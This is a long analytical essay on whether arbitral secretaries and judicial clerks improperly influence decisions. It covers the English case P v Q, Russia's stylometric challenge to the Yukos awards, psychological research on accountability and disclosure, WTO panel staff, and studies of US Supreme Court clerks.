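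Gary Born's treatise was one obstacle, because it says that an arbitrator cannot delegate "evaluating the parties' submissions and evidence", and the secretary in P v Q had helped with work of this kind. Popplewell took Born to mean that an arbitrator can't hand over the function of evaluating. On this reading, a secretary can still take part in the process, just as a law clerk can give a judge an opinion without taking over the judge's role.

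The distinction is sound but very hard for an outsider to apply. Two chairmen might both receive a secretary's analysis, edit the secretary's draft and circulate it, even though one tested the reasoning and the other only improved the prose. An outsider could hope to observe only the process, which looks the same in both cases.

Popplewell was more cautious about best practice. He acknowledged an "understandable anxiety" that secretaries might become fourth arbitrators. He advised that it is safest to give a secretary no task that involves expressing a view on the merits, because the parties can then be confident that there was no improper influence. He thought the danger might be greater for arbitrators with no judicial background than for judges, who are used to hearing a clerk's opinion and still deciding for themselves. But ignoring this advice does not necessarily justify removing an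 arbitrator, especially one who, like this chairman, is an experienced judge.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the work Popplewell approved. He held that a secretary may analyze submissions and draft procedural orders. A draft order refusing to pause a case has to explain why the latest developments don't justify a pause. Unless the chairman has already supplied the reasons, the secretary has to choose some, which means taking a view on the merits. A secretary could follow the advice by drafting strictly to instructions and asking whenever the instructions didn't cover a point.

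### A draft that seems to be the chairman's

P's most interesting argument came late in the case. (Popplewell criticized P for repeatedly changing its allegations and took this as a sign that they were weak.) It concerned what would happen if the co-arbitrators had behaved properly but the chairman had not. In outline, P argued:

1. Each co-arbitrator has a personal duty to decide and cannot delegate it.
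2. The co-arbitrators relied on the chairman to prepare draft decisions for them to review.
3. Without their knowledge, the chairman improperly left the secretary to do the part of this work that required judgment.
4. The co-arbitrators' own deciding role therefore passed through the chairman to the secretary.
5. They had therefore failed to conduct the proceedings properly, whatever they knew, and the court should remove them.

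Popplewell called this indirect delegation argument "logically incoherent", and its main problem is step 4. Asking the chairman to write a draft was a way for the co-arbitrators to do their own job, and they kept the duty to decide whether the draft was right. The chairman never held that duty on their behalf, so he could not have passed it on.

Step 5 fails for a separate reason. The statute lets a court remove an arbitrator who has personally failed to conduct the proceedings properly, and a colleague's secret failure does not count as a personal failure by an arbitrator who did the job properly. Popplewell also found no evidence for step 3. The chairman said that he edited anything the secretary drafted and adopted it as his own before circulating it, and the hours he worked supported this.

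As a fallback, P argued that the co-arbitrators should have made sure the chairman was not delegating too much. Popplewell called it "equally hopeless" and held that co-arbitrators have no duty to supervise an experienced chairman.

This seems right as a ruling about blame, since it would be harsh to remove arbitrators because someone had misled them. But P's argument also points to a problem of reliability, which the judge did not need to resolve. In their letters, the co-arbitrators said they believed the chairman had "painstakingly worked out" the drafts and was ultimately responsible for every word. They treated the drafts as his personal view and praised his wisdom and experience. If the reasoning had actually been a secretary's, they would have given it the same credit as the chairman's own.

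The co-arbitrators also said that they would probably have spent just as long on the drafts if the chairman had written them alone. That answers P's complaint about the hours, but nobody seems to have asked whether they would have read more skeptically if they had learned that the secretary had worked out the reasoning alone.

How much harm misplaced trust does depends largely on whether the co-arbitrators form their own views before reading the draft. The co-arbitrators in P v Q said they had read the papers and formed preliminary views first. If so, each could check the draft against an opinion that the secretary had not shaped. A co-arbitrator who starts with the draft has no such opinion to check it against. At worst, the chairman trusts the secretary to have been careful, the co-arbitrators trust the chairman, and all three sign an award when only the secretary, whom the parties never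 chose to decide the dispute, has really assessed it. Nothing suggests that this happened in P v Q.

After the LCIA removed the chairman, the new tribunal had to decide whether the three earlier decisions should stand. It reviewed them without the secretary and kept all three. Popplewell considered this fatal to P's case, because P also had to show that the alleged failings had caused it "substantial injustice". The review is some evidence that the secretary had not changed the results. But it was hardly a fresh look, because two of the tribunal's three members had approved the decisions the first time, and P was already trying to remove them for having done so carelessly.

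### Secret deliberations and the need for proof

Before the removal hearing, according to Bird & Bird's *English Court rules on the role of Tribunal secretaries*, P asked the court to order the co-arbitrators to disclose the instructions and questions they had sent to the secretary or been copied on, the secretary's replies, and any messages about the secretary's role. P's lawyers wanted to see how the work had been divided, and accepted that the tribunal would have to black out the substance of its deliberations.

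The lawyers could not find a case in which a court had ordered arbitrators to disclose documents for an application to remove them. Wolters Kluwer's *P v Q* describes the three tests the lawyers proposed. P argued that relevance was enough, as in ordinary litigation. Its opponent wanted disclosure only in rare cases where the complaint was strong and the documents strictly necessary. The co-arbitrators argued that the LCIA's confidentiality rules ruled out any disclosure.

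Popplewell refused the request, though he did not accept that the rules removed the court's power. He held that the documents had to be strictly necessary for a fair decision, and that these were not, because courts regularly decide such applications without them. He also relied on the Locabail case of 2000, in which the Court of Appeal held that a party who accuses a judge of bias cannot cross-examine the judge or demand the judge's papers. Linklaters' *English High Court rejects attempt to obtain disclosure from arbitrators* explains that he extended this immunity to arbitrators and to everything written for the purpose of making the decision. He rejected P's distinction between process and substance because how a tribunal goes about deciding is "as much part of the decision-making function" as the discussion of the result. Debevoise & Plimpton (2017) quote his conclusion that arbitrators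 should have to disclose documents only "in the very rarest of cases, if ever".

In the removal ruling, Popplewell separated process from function, so a secretary's deep involvement in the process did not prove that the arbitrators had given up their function. In the disclosure ruling, he protected the process because it was part of the function. The rulings don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions about who may help the arbitrators and who may see how they worked. But together they make a challenge very difficult, since evidence about the process proves little and the court will almost never order anyone to provide it.

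Deliberations are secret for good reasons. Arbitrators should be able to try out an argument and abandon it without worrying that the loser's lawyers will quote it back at them. Secrecy also protects arbitrators who vote against the party that appointed them. Linklaters adds that routine disclosure could flood the courts with requests to examine how tribunals had done their work. The co-arbitrators in P v Q were also still hearing the case, so they had to defend themselves against P while continuing to look impartial.

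Wolters Kluwer's commentary questions whether these reasons justify protection as wide as a judge's, since judges hold public office while arbitrators work for the parties under a contract. The LCIA rule protected "deliberations", and the LCIA could have written "all communications" if it had meant to cover messages about a secretary's tasks. Bird & Bird also note that the case fell under the LCIA's 1998 rules. The 2014 rules make the confidentiality of deliberations subject to any applicable law on disclosure, which gives later parties a slightly better argument. They would still face the immunity that Popplewell took from Locabail.

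Only the arbitrators have the best evidence of what they did. Wolters Kluwer's *Where Angels Fear to Tread* warns that challengers will face "considerable (if not insurmountable) evidential difficulties". P had the email only because the chairman sent it to the wrong person, and it knew the secretary's hours because the secretary billed for them. P did not dispute the co-arbitrators' honesty, and Popplewell thought their account of their work "ought to have been an end to the matter". In Total Support, the court also relied mostly on the arbitrator's word. Failed challenges are therefore weak evidence that tribunals supervise their secretaries well.

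Some of this could be fixed without exposing anyone's deliberations. A tribunal could state in its award who wrote the first draft and whether each arbitrator had read the submissions before seeing it, or the institution could confidentially compare the secretary's draft with the final text. English courts have sometimes released confidential material to people who oversee arbitrators. In one case summarized by i-law, a court released evidence from earlier court proceedings to the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators for disciplinary proceedings, because it gave more weight to maintaining the quality of arbitrators than to the parties' interest in confidentiality. That evidence did not include a tribunal's private drafts, so the case gives only limited support for letting an institution see them.

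### Does secrecy make the judgment worse?

Suppose two arbitrators in separate cases review a secretary's draft with equal care, and the parties know about the secretary in only one case. The two decisions are equally independent, and secrecy only prevents the parties from checking this. But an arbitrator who expects nobody to ask about the review might be less careful, and secrecy would then make the judgment worse too.

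Psychologists have studied a closely related question under the name accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's views to others. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability can change how people think or only what they say they think, depending mainly on who the audience is and when people learn that they will have to answer to it.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this by asking 325 participants for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Some participants learned that their answers would be anonymous. The rest expected to defend their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant. Some of them were told that this person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and some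 nothing about the person's views. Everyone had five minutes per issue to write down their thoughts, either before or after committing to a position.

The researchers then scored the written thoughts for complexity. A participant who simply condemned capital punishment as barbaric got a 1. One who considered both victims and criminals, and supported the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where there was no doubt about guilt, got a 5.

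Participants who knew their audience's politics shifted their stated opinions toward the audience's views. Those who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex and self-critical ways. Those who had already taken one put most of their effort into justifying it. In a later interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps when it starts before the decision, when people respect the audience but don't know its views, and when nobody feels pressure to defend an earlier statement.

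The co-arbitrators in P v Q were in nearly the opposite situation when they wrote their letters, because they had already made the decisions and P was accusing them of rubber-stamping. Even an honest person in that position may well overstate how independently they had thought, which is a reason to give such accounts less weight than Popplewell did. It also suggests that disclosure after a challenge would help the parties check a decision but would come too late to improve it. If arbitrators knew from the start that their institution would compare the secretary's draft with the final award, they would have more reason to read the draft critically.

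The same findings complicate Popplewell's advice about secretaries. A secretary who already knows what the chairman thinks can easily please the chairman by agreeing, while one who is asked for a reaction before hearing the chairman's view has more reason to think hard about both sides. The misdirected email may therefore have been a good way to get a useful second opinion, though such an opinion is also more likely to influence the chairman.

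These findings may not fully apply to arbitration. Arbitrators already have to write reasons for two skilled legal teams, so an extra duty to explain how they used a secretary might change their thinking very little. Studies of working professionals are also less encouraging. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, put advertising agency staff through a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found effects quite different from those in the laboratory. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015), reviewing later research, lists flawed performance evaluations among the harms linked to accountability. An arbitrator who hopes for another appointment from the same law firm might respond similarly.

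### When disclosure backfires

Telling people about a problem can also make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they got advice from people who had examined it closely. When the advisers were paid for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16.50 on average. When they were paid more for high estimates, the average rose to about $20. When the estimators were also told about this incentive, the average rose to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added.

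The researchers suggested that disclosure had made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, since the estimators had been warned. In a 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, the same researchers again found that people discounted biased advice too little, but that they did better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found a benefit of disclosure in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, more of them turned it down if they had to disclose it.

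Something similar could happen with secretaries. A chairman who has told the parties that a secretary will draft the award may feel entitled to rely on the draft, and the parties may not know how much less to trust the award. But a chairman who must report how much the secretary wrote may write more of it personally. Neither effect is certain, because the advisers in the coin experiment made money by misleading people, while an arbitrator who relies too much on a secretary is more likely to be saving time.

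Fellow arbitrators can make much better use of the information than the estimators, who could not go up to the jar and count the coins. They have the submissions and can read them before opening the draft. The chairman could tell them in a short note which reasons the secretary had worked out, so that they would know where to look hardest. The parties would not need to see the note.

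## Proving who wrote the award: the Yukos challenge

In P v Q, one side had a misdirected email as evidence. Russia had no such evidence when it tried to overturn the Yukos awards, so it hired two linguists to work out from the wording who had written them. Both concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written much of three central chapters. The Dutch courts upheld the awards without deciding whether the linguists were right, because authorship would not have shown who made the decisions.

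### The assistant's hours

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company until the Russian authorities bankrupted it with huge tax claims. In 2004, three companies that held shares in Yukos began an arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector. The arbitrators were Yves Fortier (the chairman), Charles Poncet and Stephen Schwebel. In July 2014 they unanimously found that Russia had broken the treaty and awarded the three companies a total of just over $50 billion. The arbitration had its legal seat in The Hague, so Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. Most of its arguments were unrelated to who wrote the awards, but one concerned Martin Valasek, the tribunal's assistant.

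In *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*, Živković summarizes Russia's account. At a meeting in October 2005, Fortier told the parties that Valasek would help with administration and act as a contact person. Valasek billed 381 hours up to the end of the hearings on jurisdiction. In the later phase, which covered the merits hearing and the writing of the awards, he billed 2,625 hours, 58% more than the arbitrators' average of 1,661. His fees came to €970,562.

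Russia argued that administrative work could not explain these figures. Two staff members of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the institution in The Hague that administered the case, had served as the tribunal's secretaries and billed 5,232 hours between them. Russia asked for a rough breakdown of Valasek's work. The institution refused, saying the tribunal's deliberations were confidential, and Russia took this as an admission that Valasek had taken part in them.

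Valasek's 2,625 hours, about 66 forty-hour weeks, are good evidence that he did substantive work and make it hard to believe that he was only a contact person. But the arbitrators averaged about 41 such weeks, so the hours are poor evidence that they neglected their own work. The refusal to give a breakdown is even less informative, because an institution that keeps all of a tribunal's internal work confidential would have refused whatever Valasek had done.

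### How stylometry works

Stylometry attributes a text to an author based on habits of wording. It relies mostly on small choices people make without thinking, such as how often they write "upon" instead of "on", because these depend less on the topic than nouns and verbs do.

Its most famous success concerns the Federalist Papers, essays from 1787 and 1788 in support of the proposed US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. In the essays known to be his, Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison hardly used it at all. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace combined many such differences and attributed all twelve essays to Madison.

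A typical analysis of a longer text, such as an award, goes roughly like this:

1. The analyst collects texts that each candidate is known to have written.
2. The analyst chooses features to count, such as common words, punctuation, short sequences of letters, or types of sentence structure.
3. A program counts these features in each candidate's texts and builds a numerical profile of that person's style.
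4. The analyst tests the program on other texts whose authors are known, to see how often it picks the right person.
5. The program divides the disputed text into passages and assigns each one to the candidate with the closest profile. The analyst then adds up each candidate's share.

Russia's experts, Carole Chaski and Walter Daelemans, separately used computers to compare the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and damages with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. Chaski attributed at least 60–70% of the chapters to Valasek, and Daelemans at least 41%. Each claimed to be more than 95% certain. A blog post, *The Fourth Man* (2017), gives Chaski's figure as about 70% and notes that an opposing expert criticized the method.

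### Why an award is hard to attribute

The Federalist problem was unusually easy in one respect, because there were two serious candidates and each had left plenty of essays he had written alone. Several people can work on an award over many drafts. If Valasek wrote a paragraph, Schwebel cut half of it and Fortier rewrote the last sentence, there may be no right answer to who wrote it, but a program that must name one author will still do so.

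The shareholders' own experts, Malcolm Coulthard and Tim Grant, argued that Chaski's and Daelemans's methods were unsuitable for identifying precisely who wrote which passage of a jointly written award. The Hague Court of Appeal largely agreed, and saw no reason to assume that one tribunal member always writes the text while the others suggest an occasional cut or insertion.

Another problem is that the experts, as the court described their analysis, compared Valasek only with the three arbitrators. They left out the two secretaries, who billed twice as many hours as Valasek, and the parties' lawyers. The lawyers' words may well have ended up in the awards, which consist largely of summaries of the parties' positions, because both sides had supplied summaries. A program limited to four candidates would have to attribute a lawyer's sentence to one of them.

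The known writings used for comparison may be unreliable too. Another secretary may have drafted an arbitrator's earlier awards, which would otherwise be an ideal sample of the arbitrator's style. Articles and speeches are safer, though people write a speech differently from a 600-page award.

Errors also distort the estimate of how much the assistant wrote. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method correctly identifies 80% of the assistant's passages but wrongly attributes 20% of other people's passages to the assistant. If the assistant wrote 30% of a chapter, the estimate will be 38%, with 24 points from the assistant's own passages and 14 from other people's. If the assistant wrote none of it, the estimate will be 20%. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them, but error rates measured on single-author texts may be too low for an award.

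Chaski's and Daelemans's totals are compatible, since both are minimums. However, the shareholders said the two experts disagreed about which passages they could confidently attribute to Valasek. The totals don't show how serious the disagreement was, because a method that picks out 60% of a text and another that picks out 41% could overlap on as little as 1% of it.

Valasek probably drafted a good part of these chapters. Two separate analyses pointed to him, though Russia paid for both, and his hours fit that explanation well. But the percentages are much less reliable than "more than 95% certain" suggests, because that figure is valid only if the method's assumptions hold for this text.

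### What the Hague Court of Appeal decided

The District Court of The Hague set the awards aside in 2016 for an unrelated reason. Russia had signed the Energy Charter Treaty but never ratified it, and the court held that Russia had therefore not validly agreed to arbitrate. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2020 and then had to consider Russia's other arguments, including the one about Valasek.

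Russia claimed that the arbitrators had broken their mandate to decide the case themselves, and that the tribunal had been improperly composed because it in effect had four members. The Court of Appeal quickly rejected the second claim because the three people appointed were the same three who had signed the award.

On the mandate, the court assumed, without deciding, that Valasek had supplied drafts for large parts of the chapters and that the arbitrators had used those drafts in whole or in part. It then explained why this was not enough.

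Linguists can work out who most likely wrote a text, but in the court's view they cannot tell whether that person wrote it on his own authority or on someone else's instructions. The court also found that Russia had not shown that Valasek's drafts influenced the result, because the arbitrators might have made their decisions before he wrote anything. Rainey and Sharma, two London barristers who welcomed the ruling, stress that the disputed passages could equally well have recorded decisions the arbitrators had already made by themselves.

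Russia also argued that an assistant might perhaps write memoranda, but that arbitrators must write the decisive parts of an award themselves. The court did not accept that this distinction was always clear. Much of the Yukos awards consisted of summaries, so a memorandum that Russia would have tolerated could have become the basis for a section of the award. The court was also unpersuaded by the argument about hours, because even putting the papers in order takes a very long time in a case of this size.

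The court accepted that an assistant's draft may be slanted or incomplete even when the arbitrators have given detailed instructions. But it was up to the arbitrators to "check these texts for correctness and completeness" (in the translation quoted by Puertas and Álvarez). The decisive fact was that they had chosen to take responsibility for the drafts, with or without changes. Russia had not alleged that they adopted the drafts blindly.

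But arbitrators also take responsibility for a draft when they sign it without checking it. The court could treat the signatures as sufficient only because Russia had the burden of proof and had no evidence about whether the arbitrators had checked the draft.

The court held that a tribunal may use an assistant for drafting, provided the arbitrators decide "without the influence of third parties". Taken literally, this is stricter than Popplewell's test in P v Q, which an arbitrator can pass despite some influence. It is also hard to reconcile with the court's own remark about slanted drafts, since a slanted draft is worrying only because it might influence someone. The strict wording made no difference, because Russia could not prove any influence.

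The court then reasoned that if Fortier had introduced Valasek only as an assistant and contact person, as Russia said, the tribunal had failed to inform the parties fully about his work. But it held that this was not serious enough to justify setting aside the awards. Russia had lost the chance to object during the arbitration, and the court gave it no remedy for that.

### The witness the court did not hear

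Russia offered to have Valasek questioned about what he did in his 2,625 hours and what he contributed to the tribunal's decisions, and to have both linguists give evidence. The court refused to hear evidence about who had drafted the chapters because it was already assuming that Valasek had, which made the evidence irrelevant. It refused evidence about his part in the decisions because Russia had not given enough facts to support its claim that he had played one.

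Russia needed evidence from inside the tribunal to show that Valasek had helped decide the case, but it could not get that evidence without first showing that he probably had. The court had reason to be careful, though, because if proof of drafting were enough to make an assistant testify, any party that lost a large arbitration could pay for a stylometric report and use it to get evidence about the deliberations.

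Rainey and Sharma accept that the facts "may typically be virtually impossible to expose", but don't think this excuses a challenge based on inferences. They propose that the parties agree on the assistant's role in advance. Puertas and Álvarez are less comfortable with the ruling. They recognize that some people will see it as demanding evidence that a challenger can hardly obtain, and argue that the secrecy of deliberations is not a compelling reason to withhold a general description of an assistant's functions. This seems right. The tribunal could have reported how many of Valasek's hours went on legal research, on summaries of evidence and on drafting each chapter without revealing anything the arbitrators said to one another. Such a breakdown would have made the linguists' evidence largely unnecessary, though it would not have shown who made the decisions.

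The evidence was more direct in the Italian case of Sacheri. According to Živković, Italy's Supreme Court found that the arbitrators had delegated the decision because they had said they were unable to decide anything except technical construction problems. With that admission, nobody needed to analyze the prose of the lawyer who wrote their award. Russia had no such admission, and all three Yukos arbitrators were eminent lawyers plainly capable of checking a draft.

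### The Supreme Court and the end of the case

Russia appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Before that court rules, an Advocate General gives it an independent written opinion. In this case, Vlas (2021) recommended rejecting every part of the appeal, including the complaints about Valasek.

Vlas found no generally accepted rule that an assistant may never draft the substantive parts of an award. Arbitrators would still break their mandate if they blindly adopted an assistant's text or gave the assistant an unacceptable part in the decision, but the challenger has to prove that they did. He acknowledged that this is "never easy", but thought the difficulty was justified because the accusation is so serious and because courts should be slow to interfere with awards. The seriousness of an accusation is a better reason to demand strong evidence than to refuse to hear the person who could supply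 it. Vlas nevertheless thought the Court of Appeal had been entitled to interpret Russia's offer of proof as it did.

Vlas was more careful than the Court of Appeal about signatures. Russia had complained that the arbitrators' personal mandate would mean nothing if they could delegate the drafting of a whole award and prove that they had decided it simply by signing. Vlas agreed that signatures do not by themselves prove that arbitrators performed their duty in person. They show who sat on the tribunal, much as the signatures on a judgment show which judges gave it. Arbitrators still have the personal duty, but a court will find a breach only if someone proves it.

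So the law, as Vlas describes it, requires more of arbitrators than anyone can make them show they have done. An arbitrator who signs a draft without reading it breaches the mandate, but the award still stands if nobody can find out.

In November 2021, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed the complaints about Valasek in a few lines. It used its power under Dutch law to reject a complaint without giving reasons if the complaint raises no question that matters for the unity or development of the law. The dismissal settled the point between Russia and the shareholders, but it is hard to read as an endorsement of everything the Court of Appeal had said about assistants. The reasoning is in the Court of Appeal's ruling and in Vlas.

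The Supreme Court quashed the Court of Appeal's judgments for a reason unconnected with Valasek. It held that the lower court should have considered Russia's allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration, and it sent the case to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to do so. According to the Supreme Court's summary, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*, the Hague ruling was now final on the other issues, including the tribunal's mandate.

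The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2024) left the awards in place. Russia appealed again, and the Supreme Court rejected the appeal on October 17, 2025. *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Wilts, 2025) explains that Russia had raised its fraud argument too late and that accepting it would have violated due process. The court called its decision "a definitive end" to the dispute over the awards, according to AP (2025). By then, Russia owed more than $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025).

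### An invented example with numbers

Likelihood ratios can make the Court of Appeal's distinction between writing and deciding more precise. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if one account is true than if another is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither account. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by the ratio gives the updated odds.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the buyer in the warehouse case wants to know whether the arbitrators checked Brandt's draft or merely signed it. Knowing only that the arbitrators are experienced and reputable, the buyer initially puts the chance that they merely signed at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The buyer then obtains a stylometric report that attributes most of the award to Brandt.

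If Brandt wrote the draft and the arbitrators checked it, the chance of such a report is perhaps 80%. If they merely signed it, the chance is slightly higher, say 90%, because no corrections diluted Brandt's style. If Adler wrote the award personally, the chance is only 5%. The report is therefore strong evidence that Brandt wrote the draft, since it is at least 16 times as probable if Brandt did than if Adler did. But it is weak evidence that the arbitrators merely signed, since it is only 1.125 times as probable if they signed without checking than if they checked. It moves the odds that they merely signed from 1:9 to 1:8, which raises the probability from 10% to about 11%.

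Suppose the buyer can also see the edit history, a dated record of every change to the draft. The table shows two things it might contain.

| Evidence | Probability if the arbitrators checked | Probability if they merely signed | Likelihood ratio for "merely signed" | Chance that they merely signed, after the style report and this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style report alone | 80% | 90% | 1.125 | 11% |
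| Edits correct only typing errors | 6% | 90% | 15 | 65% |
| Edits rewrite the analysis of the deduction | 40% | 1% | 0.025 | 0.3% |

The edit history can greatly change the buyer's view in either direction, while the style report hardly changes it. Even an error-free stylometric method would only prove that Brandt wrote the draft, which both accounts already agree on. Likewise, once the Court of Appeal had assumed that Valasek drafted the chapters, Russia's linguistic evidence added nothing.

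(The calculation treats the style report and the edit history as independent once we know whether the arbitrators checked. They are not quite independent, because heavy editing would also blur Brandt's style, but the style report counts for so little here that this barely matters.)

An edit history is not perfect evidence either. An arbitrator might mark up a paper copy or give comments over the phone for Brandt to type in. A careful reader may also find nothing to change. The 6% in the table assumes that this is rare, but it may be common if Brandt is very good, which would make a clean history weaker evidence about the reviewer. If the figure is 45%, a history with only typing corrections has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability to just 20%.

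Other records would help show whether the arbitrators decided the case before Brandt began to write. If they did, a note of their conclusions and main reasons, dated before the writing began, would be much more likely to exist. In Yukos, such a note could have resolved the Court of Appeal's point that the drafts might have come after the decisions.

### Who writes the rulings of the World Trade Organization

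Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc have used text analysis to study a similar question at the World Trade Organization (WTO). When one government accuses another of breaking WTO trade rules, a panel, usually of three people, hears the dispute. Many panelists are diplomats or officials who serve alongside another job. Lawyers from the WTO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, assist them. Pauwelyn and Pelc concluded that the staff influenced the writing of panel rulings more than the panelists did.

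Their question suits stylometry better than Russia's did because it was about a general pattern over many rulings. A mistake about one passage matters less, as long as the mistakes don't all favor the same side. A large collection of rulings also lets researchers check whether the style changes more when the panelists change or when the staff do. A house style could still mislead, because if panelists follow the Secretariat's templates and standard phrases, their own writing will look like the staff's.

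Like the Yukos reports, the study cannot show who decided. The WTO's working methods are better evidence of this than the wording. Staff lawyers write "issues papers" that analyze a dispute for the panelists, and they also attend the panel's deliberations. This is evidence of an opportunity to influence the decision itself, which the Court of Appeal said Russia had failed to show for Valasek.

It still doesn't prove that the staff decide, since panelists can read an issues paper and disagree with it. Unlike Russia, WTO governments also know that staff help with the law, because the WTO's dispute settlement rules expressly make the Secretariat responsible for assisting panels with the legal aspects of a case. But the governments don't see the issues paper in their own case, so they can't compare the staff's advice with the panel's ruling.

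## How far law clerks sway judges

Researchers can study clerks' influence at the US Supreme Court by comparing the same justice's votes across many sets of clerks, because the nine justices serve for many years while nearly all their clerks leave after one. This is closer to an experiment than the Yukos arbitration, which cannot be rerun with a different assistant. Researchers have found that clerks' politics have a small effect on votes overall and a larger one in the most important cases. How clerks produce this effect is much less clear.

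### What counts as influence

These studies try to measure whether an assistant influences a decision, meaning that a different assistant would have led to a different outcome. In the warehouse case, Chen's note led to a deduction of €3 million. If another lawyer would have suggested a method giving €2 million, and the tribunal would have accepted it, Chen's influence added €1 million to the deduction. But if every competent lawyer would have suggested the same method, Chen had no influence in this sense, even though Adler needed the note.

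The definition therefore misses any influence that all assistants would have in common. A judge who let clerks decide everything, and always hired clerks who thought alike, would appear uninfluenced.

William Rehnquist, a former clerk who later became chief justice, denied in 1957 that clerks sway votes. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) quotes him as saying that the idea of the clerk as "a legal Rasputin" could be "discarded at once". He thought it unreasonable to suppose that an eminent judge would "consciously abandon his own views" because a recent graduate said so. But he also suggested that clerks' "unconscious slanting" of memos might affect which cases the Court agreed to hear, according to *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (Peppers and Zorn, 2008).

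These two positions are compatible, because the denial covers only a justice who knowingly gives in. A justice who reads a slanted memo, or who changes sides after hearing a clerk's good argument, isn't knowingly giving in.

### Like-minded clerks

Clerks' influence is hard to measure mainly because justices choose their clerks. If a conservative justice hires conservative clerks and then votes conservatively, the clerks may not have affected those votes.

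Peppers and Zorn measured how strongly justices tend to hire clerks who share their politics. They wrote to about 1,000 former clerks and asked which party had been closer to their views when they clerked. Of the 532 who named a party, 397 chose the Democrats and 135 the Republicans. Peppers and Zorn estimated that a typical clerk had a 51% chance of being a Republican under the most conservative justices and a 12% chance under the most liberal ones. Justices still seem to hire this way. Lat (2026), in *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch*, quotes a 2025 paper by Tracey George, Mitu Gulati and Albert Yoon that lists "ideological compatibility" among the factors in choosing clerks.

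Comparing liberal justices with conservative ones is therefore a poor way to measure clerks' influence. Comparing the same justice across different years is better, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because justices change. A justice who drifts to the left over twenty years will probably cast more liberal votes and hire more liberal clerks, so the clerks will again seem to have caused the votes.

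Peppers and Zorn estimated clerks' influence on justices' votes from 1953 to 2005. Their main model allowed for each justice's ideology but used a single measure from the time of appointment, which weakens the estimate. In that model, replacing an all-Republican set of clerks with an all-Democratic one raised the probability of a liberal vote from 39% to 52%. Replacing the most conservative justice with the most liberal one raised it from 34% to 62%.

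The 13-point effect of clerks is probably much too large. When Peppers and Zorn gave each justice a separate baseline, the estimate fell by half, to roughly 6 points. That model still could not account for a justice whose views changed over time. They also had to guess the party of clerks who had not answered their survey, partly from the ideology of the justice who had hired the clerk, so some of the politics they attributed to clerks may be the justices' own. Peppers and Zorn acknowledge that their results don't support any particular account of how clerks affect votes.

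### Using the hiring calendar

Bonica and colleagues found a better way to separate clerks' influence from justices' own views, using the fact that justices hire clerks well before the clerks start work. They studied 66,209 votes by justices from 1960 to 2009, using an existing database that classed each vote as liberal or conservative.

The researchers measured the clerks' politics from their donations to political candidates. The method places candidates on a scale by how many donors they share, then places each donor by the candidates that person supported. Zero is the average American donor, negative scores are liberal, and one unit is a standard deviation among donors. Bill Clinton scores −0.68 and the average clerk −0.50. The researchers found donations by 72% of the 1,599 clerks who served in this period.

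Their model begins with a simple equation:

y = βc + d

Here y is the share of a justice's votes in one term (the Court's working year) that are conservative, c is the average score of that term's clerks, and d is the justice's own leaning. The number β measures the clerks' influence. The difficulty is that nobody can observe d. The researchers therefore looked at changes from one term to the next:

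Δy = βΔc + Δd

This equation gives the right β if the change in the clerks is unrelated to the change in the justice, apart from any steady trend. The hiring calendar makes this plausible. Suppose a justice suddenly becomes more conservative in 2004 and hires clerks who are more conservative that year. The justice's votes change in 2004, but the new clerks don't start until 2005. If the votes become even more conservative when the clerks start, the clerks are a better explanation than the justice's earlier change of mind.

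The researchers surveyed a random sample of former clerks, and the 62 who gave usable answers had received their offers an average of 10 months before starting. Some justices may therefore have hired partway through a change that was still affecting their votes. To check, the researchers looked only at cases from later in each term, when the justices had usually hired the next year's clerks, and got a similar estimate.

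A second check is more convincing. If a justice's drift explained both the hiring and the votes, this year's votes should also be related to the politics of next year's clerks, whom the justice is hiring at about the same time. The researchers found no clear relationship between a justice's votes and the politics of the clerks from the two terms before or the two terms after. The results could still be misleading if a justice keeps moving in the same direction in bursts of several years, because the model would not separate those bursts from a steady trend or from the clerks' influence.

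### From percentages to votes

In the preferred estimate, clerks who are one unit more conservative raise a justice's conservative vote share by about 1 percentage point (β = 0.010, standard error 0.004). For the average justice, the most liberal and most conservative sets of clerks were 1.96 units apart, which implies a difference of about 2 percentage points in conservative vote share.

Bonica and colleagues report this 2-percentage-point difference as 4% more conservative votes, because justices vote conservatively about 47% of the time and 2 is roughly 4% of 47. In the 2000s the Court decided an average of 92 cases a term, so a justice who would have cast 43 conservative votes with the most liberal clerks would have cast about 45 with the most conservative. In the 1960s, with 180 cases a term, the difference would have been between three and four votes. These figures compare the most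 liberal and most conservative clerks from a justice's whole career. One justice's clerks ordinarily vary by about 0.56 units, which would have changed about half a vote a term in the 2000s.

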